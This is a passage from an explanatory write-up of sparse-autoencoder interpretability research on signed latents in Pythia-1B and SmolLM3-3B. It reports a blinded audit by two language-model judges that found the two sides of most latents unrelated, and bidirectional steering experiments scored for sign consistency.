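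The strongest latents differ from the dictionary as a whole in how often they are two-sided. At the MLP output of SmolLM3-3B, most latents are two-sided, but no more than one of the 64 strongest is. At the attention output of Pythia-1B, only 8% of the full-width latents are two-sided, but 12 of the 64 strongest (19%) are. The widespread use of both signs at the MLP outputs therefore seems to come from latents with weaker or less balanced activations.

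Similar peaks on both sides don't imply opposite meanings either. One of the 12 attention latents is positive in sentences about Parent Revolution, an education-reform group, and negative in text about media companies that Rupert Murdoch owned. Wieciech and colleagues present it as their motivating case, but the two subjects aren't opposites. They may even be parts of one topic, since the example quoted for the negative side concerns Wireless Generation, a company that sold education technology. Another latent, at the MLP output of SmolLM3-3B, is positive at the ends of clauses in expository prose and negative in the middle of dialogue, which is closer to a contrast, though a loose one. Wieciech and colleagues chose these examples by hand and warn that they aren't evidence about signed latents in general. An AI assistant wrote the descriptions from each side's strongest activations.

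### A blinded audit

Wieciech and colleagues tested this with an audit in which the judges didn't know where the text came from. They sampled 25 two-sided latents from the half-width Sign-Aware Gated SAE at each of the six sites, or 150 latents. Some fired often and others rarely, and some used the two signs evenly while others favored one. For each side of a latent, they collected the 8 passages with the strongest activations and 4 chosen at random from the rest. They highlighted the token on which the latent fired but removed the size and sign of the activation.

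Two language models judged each latent separately. They first described what each set of passages had in common, then chose one of four relations between the sets: coherent opposition, same domain without opposition, unrelated, or indeterminate. They also judged several kinds of comparison pairs.

| What the two sets of passages came from | Number of items | Rated unrelated |
|---|---|---|
| The two sides of a Sign-Aware Gated latent | 150 | 64% |
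| The two sides of an AbsTopK latent | 30 | 59% |
| Two ordinary Gated latents with near-opposite directions | 30 | 63% |
| Two latents paired at random | 30 | 65% |
| The same side of one latent, split in half | 12 | At most 25% |

The judges found coherent opposition in two of the 135 Sign-Aware Gated latents with a consensus rating (1.5%, 95% confidence interval 0 to 4.7%) and in none of the random pairs. Wieciech and colleagues had preregistered the hypothesis that signed latents would do better than random pairs, but their tests did not support it (p = 0.70 and 0.55). One of the two exceptions, a latent in the residual stream of Pythia-1B, has concrete, countable nouns on one side and abstract plural nouns on the other, a contrast that both judges described independently.

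The judges agreed only moderately on the four relations, with a kappa of 0.50, where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement. They recognised all four of the clear opposites that Wieciech and colleagues had planted as a check, but four is a small sample. Even if the judges normally missed half of all real opposites, correcting for this would put the upper end of the confidence interval below 10% of the sampled latents. Opposites that a person could name therefore look rare in these SAEs.

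The audit is less informative about weaker relations. If a share s of the latents have sides as closely related as two halves of one side, and the rest are like random pairs, the judges would rate about 0.25s + 0.65(1 − s) of all the latents as unrelated. The observed 64% gives s = 2.5%, so the best estimate is that almost no latents have closely related sides. But the lower end of the confidence interval, 50%, gives s = 37.5%, so the data can't rule out that about a third of them do. This rough calculation ignores sampling error in the small comparison groups.

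The audit also does not cleanly separate latents that pack in two concepts from latents that are noisy. Both judges could make at least partial sense of both sides in only 36% of the latents. If each side had the same chance of being understandable, independently of the other, that chance would be 60%, since 0.6² = 0.36. Many of the "unrelated" pairs may therefore have a side with no clear meaning, rather than two clear but unrelated concepts. Using four random passages per side would have made the sides harder to interpret, because random passages include weak activations, which tend to be less specific than strong ones.

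In the audit, 59% of latents from AbsTopK, the design behind the "man" and "woman" latent, were rated unrelated, close to the 65% for random pairs. If that latent were typical, the figure should have been far lower. The comparison isn't direct, since the audit used Pythia-1B and SmolLM3-3B and included only 30 AbsTopK latents. Still, it suggests that Zhu and colleagues found an unusual latent.

The two meanings in each near-opposite Gated pair were no more closely related, but they belong to separate latents, so they don't make either latent polysemantic.

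### Steering in both directions

Wieciech and colleagues also tested what happens when an experimenter changes a latent's value. They ran this test on 146 of the 150 latents. If a latent has activation a on an input x and decoder direction d, the experimenter can set it to a new value a* by replacing x with

x′ = x + (a* − a)d

They set each latent to seven values, from strongly negative to strongly positive, on 12 passages where it was active, and recorded how each value shifted the log-probability of every possible next token. The sign-consistency score is the correlation between the shifts at the two extreme values, multiplied by −1. A score of 1 means the tokens that become likelier at one extreme become less likely at the other, in proportion, while a score of −1 means both extremes have the same effect.

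| What the experimenter changed | Sign-consistency score |
|---|---|
| One Sign-Aware Gated latent, Pythia-1B | 0.92 to 0.97, depending on the site |
| One Sign-Aware Gated latent, SmolLM3-3B | 0.52 to 0.80 |
| One AbsTopK latent | 0.83 to 0.99 |
| Two near-opposite Gated latents, driven in opposition | −0.71 to −0.38 |
| A random direction, added and subtracted | −0.49 to −0.35 |

Changing a signed latent's value therefore had a graded effect, with a pooled average of 0.83 for the Sign-Aware Gated SAE. Intermediate values mostly had intermediate effects, and the changes barely affected the language model's overall loss. Pairs of ordinary latents did not show this graded effect.

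But a high score does not mean that the two sides have opposite meanings. Any effect of a change along d has a part that reverses when the change reverses and a part that stays the same. Write these as o and e, so that the shifts at the two extremes are o + e and −o + e. If the parts are uncorrelated across tokens and the two changes are equally large, the score is

(var(o) − var(e)) / (var(o) + var(e))

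and the reversing part accounts for a share (1 + score)/2 of the variance. That share is about 92% for a score of 0.83 and between 26% and 33% for the random directions. The experiment shows that the language model responds to the latents' directions in a mostly linear way. It would do so for a packed latent too. If pushing a latent up made female names likelier and legal terms less likely, and pushing it down did the reverse, the score would be 1.

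The score does give some evidence about how the model uses the direction. Suppose later layers read the two sides separately, each through its own ReLU, as the toy networks of Elhage and colleagues do with antipodal pairs. On a passage where the positive feature is active, raising the latent strengthens that feature, while lowering it far enough removes the feature and then adds the other one. If the removal and the addition affect the output equally, the shifts from raising and lowering the latent have a correlation of −1/√2, which gives a score of 0.71. The scores on Pythia-1B are well above that, so the direction seems to act more like one continuous quantity in that model. The scores on SmolLM3-3B are close to 0.71 or below it, so they don't show which description fits.

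The audit used the same population of latents, and its judges rarely found that a latent's two sides were opposites. Latents with unrelated sides must therefore have scored high too. So Wieciech and colleagues limit their claims to saving capacity and to effects under intervention, and don't claim that a signed latent is usually a meaningful axis.

The Gated pairs' low scores are also weaker evidence for signed latents than they seem. If two latents had exactly opposite directions, raising the second would be the same as lowering the first, and the pair would score as well as a signed latent. The low scores suggest that even the most opposed pairs in those SAEs weren't very opposed. A closer comparison would both add and subtract the direction of a single non-negative latent. The encoder's ReLU doesn't prevent this, because the experimenter changes the language model's activations directly.

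Subtracting a latent's direction is a standard way to suppress a concept. Zhu and colleagues write that in ordinary SAEs, by convention, a positive value encourages the concept and a negative value suppresses it, and that they steer AbsTopK in a similar way. With a signed latent, a negative value may also add a concept. Pushing the "man" and "woman" latent below zero would favour "woman" instead of removing gender, and pushing a packed latent below zero could bring legal terms into a passage about names. A researcher would need to know what both sides of a signed latent do before steering with it.
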